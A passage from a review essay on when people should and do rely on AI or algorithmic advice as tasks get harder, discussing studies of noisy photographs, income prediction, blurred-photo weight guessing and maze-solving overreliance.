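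Difficulty should change whether a person follows the algorithm only if it changes which of them is more accurate. If harder items lower the person's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent and the algorithm's from 95 to 75, the person should follow the algorithm on both easy and hard items. If the algorithm's accuracy instead falls from 80 to 75 per cent, the person should rely on their own judgment for the easy items and follow the algorithm on the hard ones.

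People can beat this rule if they can recognise some of the algorithm's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates an advised person's accuracy by adding up three kinds of case: both were right, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and took correct advice. In the example with accuracies of 60 and 80 per cent, someone who always takes the advice will be right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who takes 80 per cent of the correct advice when they are wrong, but only 30 per cent of the wrong advice when they are right, will be right 82 per cent of the time. If people can't tell good advice from bad, being more willing to take it helps when the AI is more accurate than they are and can hurt when it is less accurate.

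### Why people might get this roughly right

People who rely more on an algorithm when they feel unsure may be following these rules without calculating anything, because low confidence is often a fair sign that their own answer is wrong. If the algorithm is about equally accurate on every item, only the person's own error varies, so a sense of that error is enough to judge when to rely more on the algorithm.

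Many algorithms do stay accurate on tasks where people fail. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI teammates, AI was more accurate than people by over 20 percentage points on 45 per cent of the questions, while people were more accurate by that much on only 11 per cent. The questions' difficulty also varied more between sets for people than for the AI. Someone who finds one of these questions hard has good reason to think that the AI will do better.

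People also seem to consider both their own accuracy and the AI's. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 images was over 21, and received recommendations from an AI. The estimated weight they gave these recommendations was about 0.03 lower for participants who were 10 points more confident in their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and about 0.03 higher for those who believed the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate. But this is a comparison between people, so it doesn't show that anyone changed the weight from one image to the next.

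### Noisy photographs

A better test is to vary the difficulty of each item and compare people's reliance on advice with the best they could have done. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) did this with 132 people, who sorted 256 photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. The photographs had eight levels of added noise, from none to severe.

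Participants had help from an AI classifier on 192 of the photographs. Its display shaded the 16 categories green, with darker green for more likely answers. Participants saw the correct answer after each photograph. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. One was less accurate than people on average, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate.

All three classifiers made people more accurate, even the one that was less accurate than they were. The classifier also did badly on photographs where people had low confidence. But people were much more accurate than the classifier on these photographs, so they weren't simply deferring to it whenever they felt unsure. However, participants rated their confidence while they could see the classifier's shading, which may itself have lowered their confidence if it was pale and spread over several categories.

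Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared people's results with an upper limit, in which a photograph counted as correct if either the person or the classifier got it right. People came close to this limit, which they could reach by choosing between the two answers only if they always knew which one was right. But the shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so people could sometimes find the right answer when neither they nor the classifier would have picked it first.

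In companion experiments with the same photographs, 75 people answered before they saw the classifier's answer, which made it possible to see when they switched. They switched more often when they had low confidence, when the classifier had high confidence, and when the classifier was more accurate overall, as the rule for choices recommends. The classifiers' help improved accuracy most at middling levels of noise, so advice did not keep getting more useful as the task got harder. People hardly needed help with the clear photographs, and their accuracy on the noisiest ones was close to chance.

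These conditions make it easier to give advice the right weight. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think that participants were helped by this expertise, by having to state their confidence and by getting feedback after every photograph.

### Predicting incomes

People did worse on a less familiar task. In *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), people used a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 70 per cent of the cases, about as often as unaided people in a pilot. It also gave a confidence score that matched its accuracy fairly well. It was right on 8 of the 10 high-confidence cases and 6 of the 10 low-confidence cases.

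In a small preliminary study, Ma and colleagues found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy on this task. The researchers therefore estimated each person's chance of being right from that person's earlier predictions. Participants made 20 predictions alone, and a program turned these into a set of rules that the participant could correct. For each new case, the program applied the rules to ten similar cases with known answers and checked how often the rules were right.

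Ma and colleagues tested this method on 30 people, looking only at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. The method, which compares the person's estimated chance of being right with the AI's, picked the right side in 76 per cent of these cases. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70 per cent did so in 67 per cent.

In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues analysed the answers of 289 people, who made 20 more predictions in one of five groups. People working alone were right 72.1 per cent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 72.0 per cent, so that information didn't help. They agreed with the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

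A third group saw the AI's answer along with the estimated chances that the AI and the participant were each right, and scored 75.8 per cent. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a gain that large over the group that saw only the AI's confidence would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Nineteen of the 59 people in the third group said they followed whichever side was more likely to be right, while 15 said they ignored the figures.

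For the other two groups, the program compared the person's and the AI's chances of being right. When it rated the person more likely to be right, one group answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the other group never saw it. The first group scored 76.7 per cent and the second 75.4 per cent, but only the first group's gain over the group that saw the AI's confidence was clearly significant.

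Correct advice could help only a little in this experiment, because people working alone were already right in about 80 per cent of the cases that the AI got right. Even so, the results make it doubtful that people reliably follow the rule by themselves.

### Knowing the accuracies is not always enough

Newer work suggests that people also make mistakes when they have the information they need. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, ran two experiments with 89 people, who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Some trials were harder than others because the share of dots moving together varied. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then answered again.

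Each participant worked with seven advisers. These included one that was more accurate than the participant, one that was less accurate, and one with the same accuracy and pattern of confidence. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best final answer the participant could have given with the information they had.

People adapted to the different advisers, but they still put too much weight on their own judgement and confidence, which hurt their accuracy especially with the better advisers. In the second experiment, participants made the same errors even after reading descriptions of their own accuracy and the adviser's. They couldn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser in general to individual trials.

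Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a similar problem in a study of fact-checking. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI.

If people normally give a good algorithm too little weight, relying on it more when a task is hard may bring them closer to the best weight, even if they do so for a bad reason. They may also end up giving it too much weight. Bednarik and Schultze cite Gino and Moore's work on human advisers as evidence that people overrate advice, relative to their own estimates, when a task seems very difficult.

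Other people may hardly adjust the weight they give to advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with advice from a bot. Most participants' behaviour fitted simple averaging, in which people move their estimate a fixed share of the way towards the advice, however far away it is. The displays were all much alike, so a fixed weight may have been about right.

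Giving an algorithm the same weight on every item is a bigger problem when items differ. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people do this even when they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. On hard items, they would then lean too little on an algorithm that does better on such items and too much on one that does worse.

### What a person would need to know

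To apply the rule for estimates, people need to know their own typical error on similar items, the algorithm's typical error on those items, and how much of that error the two share. For choices, they only need to know whether they or the algorithm is more likely to be right.

A rough idea of how one's own accuracy compares with the adviser's is often good enough. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that if someone's error is 50 per cent larger than the adviser's, weighting the two estimates by perceived accuracy beats simple averaging even when that person misjudges the difference by 50 per cent. The person with an error of 20 has four times the variance of the algorithm with an error of 10. If they think their variance is only a third larger, they will give the advice a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8, and their final error will be 10.3 instead of 8.9, which is still about half their error without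 advice.

Overrating the algorithm can increase error much more. If its error on hard items is 40 but the person thinks it is still 10, they will give it a weight of 0.8. Their final error will be about 32, compared with 20 if they had ignored the advice.

People usually don't know how accurate the algorithm is on items like the one in front of them. They have some sense of their own error, even if a poor one, but they can't feel how hard an item is for the algorithm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 low-confidence items, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A reliable confidence score for each answer, or feedback on many similar items, can supply the missing information, and the people who sorted noisy photographs had both.

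An algorithm's overall accuracy can't replace this information. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. A person gets 90 per cent of the easy items right and 70 per cent of the hard ones, and an algorithm gets 80 per cent right overall. If the algorithm gets 80 per cent of both kinds right, the person should trust themselves on the easy items and the algorithm on the hard ones. If it gets 95 per cent of the easy items right and 65 per cent of the hard ones, they should do the reverse. Someone who knows only the overall figure and that the item feels hard can't tell which of these algorithms they are using.

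## Do people treat the feeling of difficulty as a cue to defer?

People rarely know how accurate an adviser is on a particular task, but they do know how hard the task feels. They may therefore use that feeling as a shortcut, becoming less confident when a task feels hard and deferring without considering whether the adviser is also more likely to get it wrong.

Deferring when a task feels hard often leads to the same behaviour as carefully comparing one's own accuracy with the algorithm's. In the crowd-counting experiments, people who gave the algorithm more weight on larger crowds may have reasoned that software counts them better, or they may just have felt unsure of their own estimates. When the advice was correct, relying on it more was sensible in either case.

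To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make the task harder while keeping relative accuracy constant. For estimates, the person's typical error and the adviser's must grow by the same factor, so that the best weight to give the advice stays the same. If people still give the advice more weight, they are either responding to the difficulty itself or wrongly believe that it reduces the adviser's accuracy less than their own. Asking them how accurate they think the adviser is on each item would help to distinguish these explanations. The experimenter also has to avoid the distance trap by comparing initial answers that were equally far from the advice.

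### Gino and Moore's blurred photographs

Experimenters can keep relative accuracy constant by taking the advice from someone doing the same task. Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported two such studies in a working paper, *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), which became a journal article in 2007. It is the most cited work on difficulty and advice.

In *The joint influence of Task Difficulty and Performance Feedback on Advice Utilization* (Wulf, 2020), participants guessed people's weight from photographs, some blurred to make the task harder. They guessed once, then saw the same photograph again with the guess of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and gave a final answer. They also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true weight. After four practice rounds, clear and blurred photographs alternated. Everyone received $10 for turning up and could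 earn up to $20 for accuracy.

In one study the advice appeared automatically, and in the other, participants had to click a button to see it. In *How Investors Do (or Don't) Take Advice*, LeCompte reports 61 participants, mostly university students, but doesn't make clear whether that number covers one study or both.

In both studies, Gino and Moore reported that people were less confident about the blurred photographs and gave more weight to advice about them. According to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this literature, participants who had to click a button to get the advice did so on almost every trial, even for clear photographs, and used the advice about as much as people who received it automatically. Lower confidence statistically accounted for only part of the effect of blurring on how much weight people gave the advice.

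Gino and Moore also claimed that people gave the advice too much weight on the blurred photographs and too little on the clear ones. This is a stronger claim than saying that people gave advice more weight when the photographs were blurred. Participants and advisers were doing the same task, so their guesses should have been about equally accurate on average, whether the photographs were clear or blurred. The best average weight was therefore about a half for both. *Context of advice* warns that equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own estimate, and an unusually good guesser should have given the advice less than half. But because participants and advisers were paired at random, such differences roughly cancel out across the group.

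Here too, distance could explain why the weight on advice rose, since blurring would have put first guesses further from the advice. But distance is a poor explanation for a weight above a half, because the curve Schultze and colleagues fitted to their own data stayed well below a half even at its peak.

### What is known about the data

The 2007 article is now in doubt. After concerns about the data in several of Gino's other papers, researchers who had published with her began reporting who collected the data for each study on a website called Many Co-Authors. In a statement there, last updated on 25 November 2024, Moore writes that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for both studies. He says he never had access to the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results.

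Moore also writes that a replication "fails to confirm the results", and that he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true or replicable. He links to the replication on the Open Science Framework (a site where researchers share data and materials), but gives no design, sample size or estimates. We therefore can't tell from his statement whether the replication was large enough to count heavily against the original, or which result failed. The replication may have found that blurring had no effect on the weight, or that it raised the weight but not above a half.

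Moore, Gino's only co-author on the 2007 article, cannot check its results against the data and reports a failed attempt to repeat them. That is reason enough not to rest the claim of overweighting on this article alone. None of this establishes misconduct in the article. Moore doesn't allege any, and the concerns about Gino's other papers are about other data. A replication can also fail because the original result was a fluke or because the new study differed in some way that mattered.

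Much of the literature treats the article's findings as settled because that work was published before Moore's statement. Bednarik and Schultze relied on the article in 2015, and Wulf partly based her own experiment on it.

### Evidence from other experiments

Research besides Gino and Moore's also supports the simpler finding that people give advice more weight on harder tasks. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) had participants estimate the number of coins in a jar from a clear or blurred photograph. People felt less confident on the difficult tasks and discounted advice less. *Context of advice* reports that confidence accounted for the whole effect of difficulty in this study, as we would expect if difficulty affects people's use of advice through how hard the task feels.

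But Wang and Du measured confidence in this comparison rather than changing it. A person who can barely make out the coins is likely to be unsure and also to make an estimate far from the advice, so that distance could produce some of the same pattern. Discounting advice less also doesn't mean giving it too much weight. Someone who raises the weight they give advice from 0.3 to 0.45, when the best weight is 0.5, has become more accurate.

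People may give advice more weight on hard tasks without treating difficulty as a cue to defer. *Seeking advice* discusses the idea that people normally favour their own answers because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's. On a hard task they have fewer reasons for their first answer, so they have less cause to favour it. If this fully explained the increase, the weight on a peer's advice should rise towards a half and stop there. A weight reliably above a half would suggest that people do treat difficulty as a cue to defer, or that they have a mistaken belief about the adviser, so that is the part of Gino and Moore's findings that most needs confirming.

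Other experiments changed how people felt without making the task harder. *Context of advice* describes work by See and colleagues (2011), who manipulated people's sense of power. Those who felt more powerful took less advice, partly because they were more confident. This suggests that confidence affects reliance even when its source is unrelated to the task.

The same chapter describes an experiment by Yonah and Kessler (2021) in which people judged the direction of moving dots. In one condition the dots had no correct direction, so no adviser could have had an advantage. People were more willing to take advice in that condition than in conditions where they were right 67 per cent of the time on average. They seem to have deferred because the task felt difficult, although people who believe they missed a correct answer may reasonably think that someone else saw it.

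Bogert's bail experiment suggests that a feeling of difficulty isn't enough to make people defer. Its difficulty labels were random, so they couldn't have changed anyone's relative accuracy. The labels lowered confidence but didn't increase the weight people put on advice. However, they may have produced only a weak feeling of difficulty.

The noisy-photograph experiment is also evidence against a simple version of the shortcut, since participants didn't always defer to the classifier when they felt unsure. But they could see the classifier's uncertainty, so people may use the shortcut mainly when they lack this information.

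### An adviser who is always ten points better

In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) came closer to keeping relative accuracy constant. They asked 24 people to judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. A program kept adjusting the difference in dots so that people would get about 75 per cent right on easy trials and 65 per cent on hard ones. A recorded voice then gave advice that was right about 85 per cent of the time on easy trials and 75 per cent on hard ones, so the adviser was about ten percentage points more accurate than the participant at both levels.

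In half of the blocks, advice was free on most trials. In the other half, participants could buy it for one point. They gained five points for a correct final answer and lost five for a wrong one, so ten percentage points of extra accuracy were worth one point on average, the same as the price of advice. Someone who knew only whether a trial was easy or hard would therefore have had no reason to buy more advice on the hard ones.

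Participants bought advice on a quarter of the trials. They bought it about 80 per cent of the time when they were least confident and never when they were most confident. Once the analysis included confidence, difficulty no longer reliably predicted whether they bought advice.

This fits the shortcut, but it also fits a careful comparison of accuracies. The adviser's accuracy at each level did not depend on whether the participant was right, so the adviser's advantage was greatest when participants were most likely to be wrong. Participants had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong, as their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 50 was 18 when they were right and 14 when they were wrong. If someone has a 55 per cent chance of being right on a hard trial and the adviser has a 75 per cent chance, buying and following the advice gains two points on average for a price of one.

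The analysis also doesn't show whether people bought more advice on hard trials overall, as we would expect if they used the shortcut. The study had too few participants to estimate the effect of difficulty precisely, so a sizeable effect can't be ruled out.

People seemed to rely on a shortcut more when using the advice than when deciding whether to buy it. When free advice contradicted them, they changed their answer only 32 per cent of the time, although the adviser was right in more than 60 per cent of disagreements. The rate at which they changed their answer fell from 54 per cent in the quarter of trials where they were least confident to 11 per cent in the quarter where they were most confident.

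Disagreement with the adviser shifted people's confidence most when they started out sure. If they had combined their own confidence with the adviser's accuracy in the best way, the shifts would have been largest when they started out unsure. In most responses, people ignored the advice, kept their answer with slightly less confidence, or switched sides with very little confidence. Confident people had larger shifts because switching sides moved them further along the scale. Pescetelli and colleagues conclude that people followed simple strategies of accepting or ignoring advice, though the mix varied a lot from person to person.

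Low confidence made people defer more, but even in the least confident quarter of trials, they changed their answer only a little more than half the time when the adviser disagreed.

### Feeling worse than other people

According to LeCompte, Gino and Moore thought that a hard task lowers people's confidence in themselves and raises their confidence in others. There is good evidence, separate from their advice studies, that how people compare themselves with others depends on difficulty. Kruger (1999) found that people rate themselves above average at easy abilities and below average at difficult ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman replicated this with 756 people in a preregistered study, *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022).

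Moore and Healy (2008) attribute this pattern to people having imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. The less information people have, the closer their estimates stay to what they expected beforehand, so their estimates of others stay closer than their estimates of themselves.

Suppose someone expects everyone to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be hard, and everyone scores 2. If their estimate of their own score moves two-thirds of the way from 5 to the truth, they will think they scored 3. If their estimate of other people's scores moves only a third of the way, they will think the others scored 4. They now believe they did worse than average, although everyone scored the same. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, the same person will guess 7 for themselves and 6 for the others, and think they did better than average.

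This could produce the pattern in advice-taking that Gino and Moore reported. Suppose people expect a typical error of 20 pounds when guessing weights, but the true figure is 8 pounds for clear photographs and 32 for blurred ones, for both participants and advisers. The table uses the same fractions as earlier, two-thirds and one-third, and applies the formula for the best weight to give advice (assuming independent errors) to the errors people believe are typical.

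| Photograph | True error, both | Own error, as believed | Adviser's error, as believed | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Blurred | 32 | 28 | 24 | 0.58 |

The right weight is 0.5 in both rows. A person can therefore give advice too much weight on hard items while trying to compare accuracies. This person considers how hard the task is for the adviser but underestimates that difficulty, so they aren't strictly using the shortcut. Both behaviours look the same in a study that records only how far people move towards the advice.

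People who misjudged the adviser should correct how much weight they give its advice once they learn how well it does on hard items, while people who defer because an item feels hard have no reason to. Participants in experiments by Zonca and colleagues kept making the same errors after reading about their own accuracy and the adviser's, so mistaken beliefs can't be the only problem. But their main error was giving advice too little weight.

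Moore and Healy's explanation is about comparisons with other people, but it may apply even more strongly to an algorithm, since most people know less about which tasks are hard for an algorithm. If people in the example believed that the algorithm's error was 20 pounds for every photograph, the weight on its advice would rise from 0.26 for the clear photographs to 0.66 for the blurred ones. This could be one reason difficulty raised the weight slightly more for the algorithm's advice than for the crowd's in Bogert and colleagues' experiments.

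### When copying under uncertainty pays

Biologists who study social learning call a similar shortcut "copy when uncertain", and many consider it a good rule. An animal can solve simple problems alone, but on difficult ones trial and error becomes slow, unreliable and sometimes dangerous. Pescetelli and colleagues cite Morgan and colleagues (2012) among several studies in which people and other animals used social information more on harder tasks. Morgan and colleagues tested people on several computer tasks and found that they copied others more when a task was harder and when they were less confident, and that this generally helped them.

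Deferring when a task feels difficult is an attractive rule because people need to know only how unsure they are, which takes no effort to find out. Learning how accurate an adviser is on each kind of item may take many trials with feedback.

Giving a peer's estimate too much weight also adds fairly little error. If two people each have a typical error of 20 and their errors are independent, the best weight on the peer's estimate is 0.5, which reduces the error to 14.1. A weight of either 0.3 or 0.7 reduces it to 15.2. People who usually give advice a weight of about 0.3 would therefore do no worse by moving to 0.7 on hard items, and would do better with any weight in between.

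The rule of deferring when unsure depends on confidence being a good guide to error. Among Pescetelli and colleagues' participants, those whose confidence best separated their right answers from their wrong ones were also the most consistent in buying advice when unsure. But confidence separated right from wrong less well on hard trials than on easy ones, so the cue was least reliable where people had most reason to want help. It also fails on questions that are harder than they feel, such as trick questions, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer feels no need to defer.

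Deferring also helps only if the adviser knows something that the person doesn't. If both misread a blurred photograph in the same way, copying the adviser doesn't correct the error. Nor does copying help if the adviser was also unsure and copied someone else. When many people defer on questions they find hard, fewer of them work out their own answers to those questions than to easier ones, so a large majority may rest on a handful of independent judgements.

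Copying the advice does substantial harm when the adviser's accuracy falls faster than the person's as the task gets harder, because the person then feels the strongest urge to defer on the items where the advice is worst.

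## How much does the cost of checking explain?

People may also rely on an algorithm because checking its answer takes work. Someone looking at a 50-by-50 maze may accept the exit an AI suggests because they don't want to spend a minute tracing the path, even if they don't think the AI is better at mazes than they are. Harder tasks usually take longer to check, so this explanation also predicts that people rely on advice more as tasks get harder.

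If people accept wrong answers to save effort, they should accept fewer when checking takes less effort or a right answer pays more. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested both predictions in their maze studies.

### When a check is worth the effort

Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the chance that checking finds and fixes an error, B the value of a right answer and c the effort of checking. Someone who accepts the AI's answer unchecked is right with probability a. Someone who checks is also right when the AI was wrong and the check worked, which adds (1 − a) × d. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

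(1 − a) × d × B > c

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, and the formula is a simple version of it.

If a right answer is worth 50 cents, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and checking always exposes its errors, a check is worth 10 cents. The maze studies paid $4 for 20 minutes, so 10 cents is the pay for 30 seconds of work. On a harder task where checking catches only half of the errors, a check is worth 5 cents, or 15 seconds of work, and it probably takes longer too. But if the AI's accuracy also falls to 60 per cent on the harder task, a check is again worth 10 cents.

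Difficulty can therefore give people reasons both to check less and to check more. On a harder task, checking takes more effort and is less likely to succeed, but there may also be more errors to find. People who don't notice that the AI has got worse will respond only to the reasons to check less.

The formula assumes that checking never leads people to reject a correct answer. If they wrongly reject a share f of the AI's correct answers, the value of a check falls by a × f × B. For example, if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and checks catch half of its errors, rejecting one correct answer in eight makes checking worthless, even if it takes no effort.

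Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, tried to get people to think harder by using "cognitive forcing", such as making them wait before they could see the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI but also fewer correct ones, and their overall performance did not improve significantly.

Once someone has traced an open path through a maze to an exit, they know the answer is right, so they have little reason to reject it. Few judgements about loans or X-rays can be confirmed so conclusively.

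### Harder mazes and highlighted paths

In the first maze study, half of the 340 participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. The other half also saw an explanation, a highlighted line showing the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this line went through a wall.

Participants practised first alone and then with the AI. They learned after each practice maze whether they were right, but got no feedback during the test. People in the easy and medium group each did 30 test mazes and saw six wrong suggestions, while people in the hard group each did 15 and saw only three.

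The table gives the main results of this study and two of the later ones. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers people accepted to wrong answers they rejected. The last column shows how each change would affect someone who otherwise accepted half of the AI's wrong answers, a starting point chosen only for illustration.

| Change | Maze | Fall in log-odds of overreliance | 95% interval | From 50%, overreliance falls to |
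|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, no explanation | – | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | 2% |
| Add highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 46% |
| Add highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 29% |
| Add highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 15% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 16% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 16% |
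| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 28% |
| Add highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 8% |

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state the unit of their coefficients, but it is almost certainly log-odds. One coefficient from their third study is 41.7, with an interval that reaches 154, and a difference in percentage points can't exceed 100. Log-odds can get that large when one group accepts no wrong answers, as happened in that study.

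Without explanations, people accepted far more wrong answers from the AI on medium mazes than on easy ones. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that overreliance rises with difficulty, since the same people did both sizes. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that overreliance was highest on the hard mazes, but they report no test comparing hard mazes with the other two sizes. A different group did the hard mazes. They saw no easier ones for comparison and had half as much practice, and any of these differences could have affected how they used the AI.

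The estimated benefit of a highlighted path grows with the size of the maze, from 0.16 to 0.92 to 1.74. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because a highlighted path saves little work on a maze that people can solve at a glance. But the intervals overlap, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't test whether the benefit was larger on hard mazes than on easy ones. Explanations also had less overreliance to remove on the easy mazes.

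They treat the result for easy mazes as confirming their hypothesis that explanations make no difference on those mazes, because the interval includes zero. That reading is generous, since the interval also includes both a fivefold increase and an almost ninefold decrease in the odds of accepting a wrong answer.

### Two failed hypotheses and an abandoned task

The first study did not support two of its five hypotheses. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighted paths to reduce overreliance on the medium mazes, but the interval for that effect includes zero. They suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough. In an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues wrote in a caption that explanations helped on medium mazes, which contradicts the analysis in the same paper.

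The other failed hypothesis concerned need for cognition, a personality measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. If overreliance comes from avoiding effort, people who like effort should check the AI anyway and gain less from an explanation that makes checking easier. The researchers did not find this pattern on the hard mazes (estimate 0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49). It did appear in an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, where the gap between people with and without explanations was smaller among those who liked thinking more.

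A later study, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), suggests the opposite. It tested 474 people who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text, and found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from AI explanations. People who like mental effort may depend less on an explanation but also be more willing to read one.

Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two preregistered studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph for the easy version and five for the hard one. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the values. They think the five-paragraph version was too easy because people could skim it for key words. In one study, at least 7 of the 17 people who did the hard version without explanations wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or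 searched.

That is a plausible reason to change the task, but it means the published results come from a task the researchers chose after another had shown little. They also changed their theory between the two tasks. They first expected explanations to add work on easy tasks, but later expected only that explanations would not save any.

### Making the explanation harder or easier to check

In the second study, 170 new participants read the AI's path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of seeing it on the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who had seen the highlighted path, on both medium and hard mazes. The written directions were no better than no explanation. This fits the account, since following dozens of directions square by square is about as much work as solving the maze.

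This comparison is weaker than an ordinary experiment because Vasconcelos and colleagues reused the highlighted-path group from the first study instead of recruiting both groups together.

The third study, which was exploratory, made the AI's errors more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where the AI went through a wall. For another 15, the path turned blue from that point on, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong.

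The result is based on about 45 decisions. Few real systems could offer such an explanation, because an AI that could detect its own illegal step and colour it blue could usually choose another path. Even an ordinary explanation seldom makes checking much easier than doing the task. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few methods that do this and may need to build some.

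The fifth study measured how much money people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between doing a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and doing it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The lower payment started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices, to find the point at which a person valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

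These amounts are small because 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on easy ones. The printed rule for changing the payment also contains an error. Someone who takes the explanation at 50 credits should next be offered 25, and then less than 25 if they take it again, but the formula raises that last offer to 37.5. If the software followed this formula, the study could not have recorded anyone as giving up more than about two-thirds of the payment.

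### Did people skip the check or miss the error?

People may accept a wrong answer because they didn't check it or because they checked and missed the error. Only skipping the check is a choice to save effort. Harder mazes make both more likely, so a rise in overreliance doesn't by itself show that people chose to check less.

Suppose people check a share k of the AI's wrong answers, find the error in a share d of those checks, and otherwise accept the answer. Then

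overreliance = 1 − k × d

Suppose people check the advice on nine in ten easy mazes and catch every error in the ones they check. Their overreliance is 10 per cent. On hard mazes they again check nine in ten, but catch only six in ten of the errors in those, so their overreliance rises to 46 per cent even though they put in at least as much effort. An experimenter who saw only the acceptance rates could easily conclude that people had stopped checking.

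Explanations have the same problem. A line drawn through a wall reduces the effort of looking for an error and also makes the error easier to see. The blue path is the extreme case, since the person no longer has to find the error. It shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but it doesn't explain why they accept other answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, with options ranging from solving the maze without it to always choosing its suggestion. They don't report the answers or any record of time or clicks on individual mazes.

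The fourth study provides better evidence that some overreliance on hard mazes is a choice. In it, 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger. The bonus changed neither the mazes nor the AI's explanations, so people must have been able to do better for the smaller bonus and not tried as hard.

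But the effect of the higher bonus is modest for such a large change in pay. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the test mazes, so if checking always worked, a check was worth a quarter of a cent at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. This fiftyfold increase cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, while drawing the AI's path on the maze cut them by a factor of about 12.

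Money probably mattered less for two reasons. First, people had other motives for getting the mazes right, such as enjoyment, which a few mentioned, so a right answer was worth more to them than the bonus. Second, a highlighted path can help people who look for an error and don't find it, but money can't. The study doesn't show how much each reason contributed. Everyone also saw both bonuses, and the contrast may have made the 1-cent half feel less worthwhile than it would have alone.

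Overreliance may also have risen with maze size because people became less accurate relative to the AI. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time at every size, whereas people in the pilot studies averaged 83.5 per cent across all sizes. Every test worker had solved the easy mazes used in the study, so people were probably better than the AI on those and no better, or worse, on the larger ones. It would then have been reasonable to rely on the AI more as the mazes grew, even if checking had taken no effort. Participants didn't know the AI's accuracy, but they had seen it make mistakes during practice and had tried mazes of each size in their group without it.

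### Hard to decide without being more work

Researchers can separate the effort of checking advice from the ability to detect its errors by making a task harder but not longer. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, but some plausibly fit more than one profession.

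Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about the profession when they worked without AI. The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across the five professions. A biography therefore counts as easy even if everyone agrees on the wrong profession.

Participants first classified some biographies alone and then others with an AI, which was right on about 74 per cent of them. The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and on which most of 12 volunteers had disagreed with it. Each participant saw nine of these alone and five with the AI's wrong answer above the text. About half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer.

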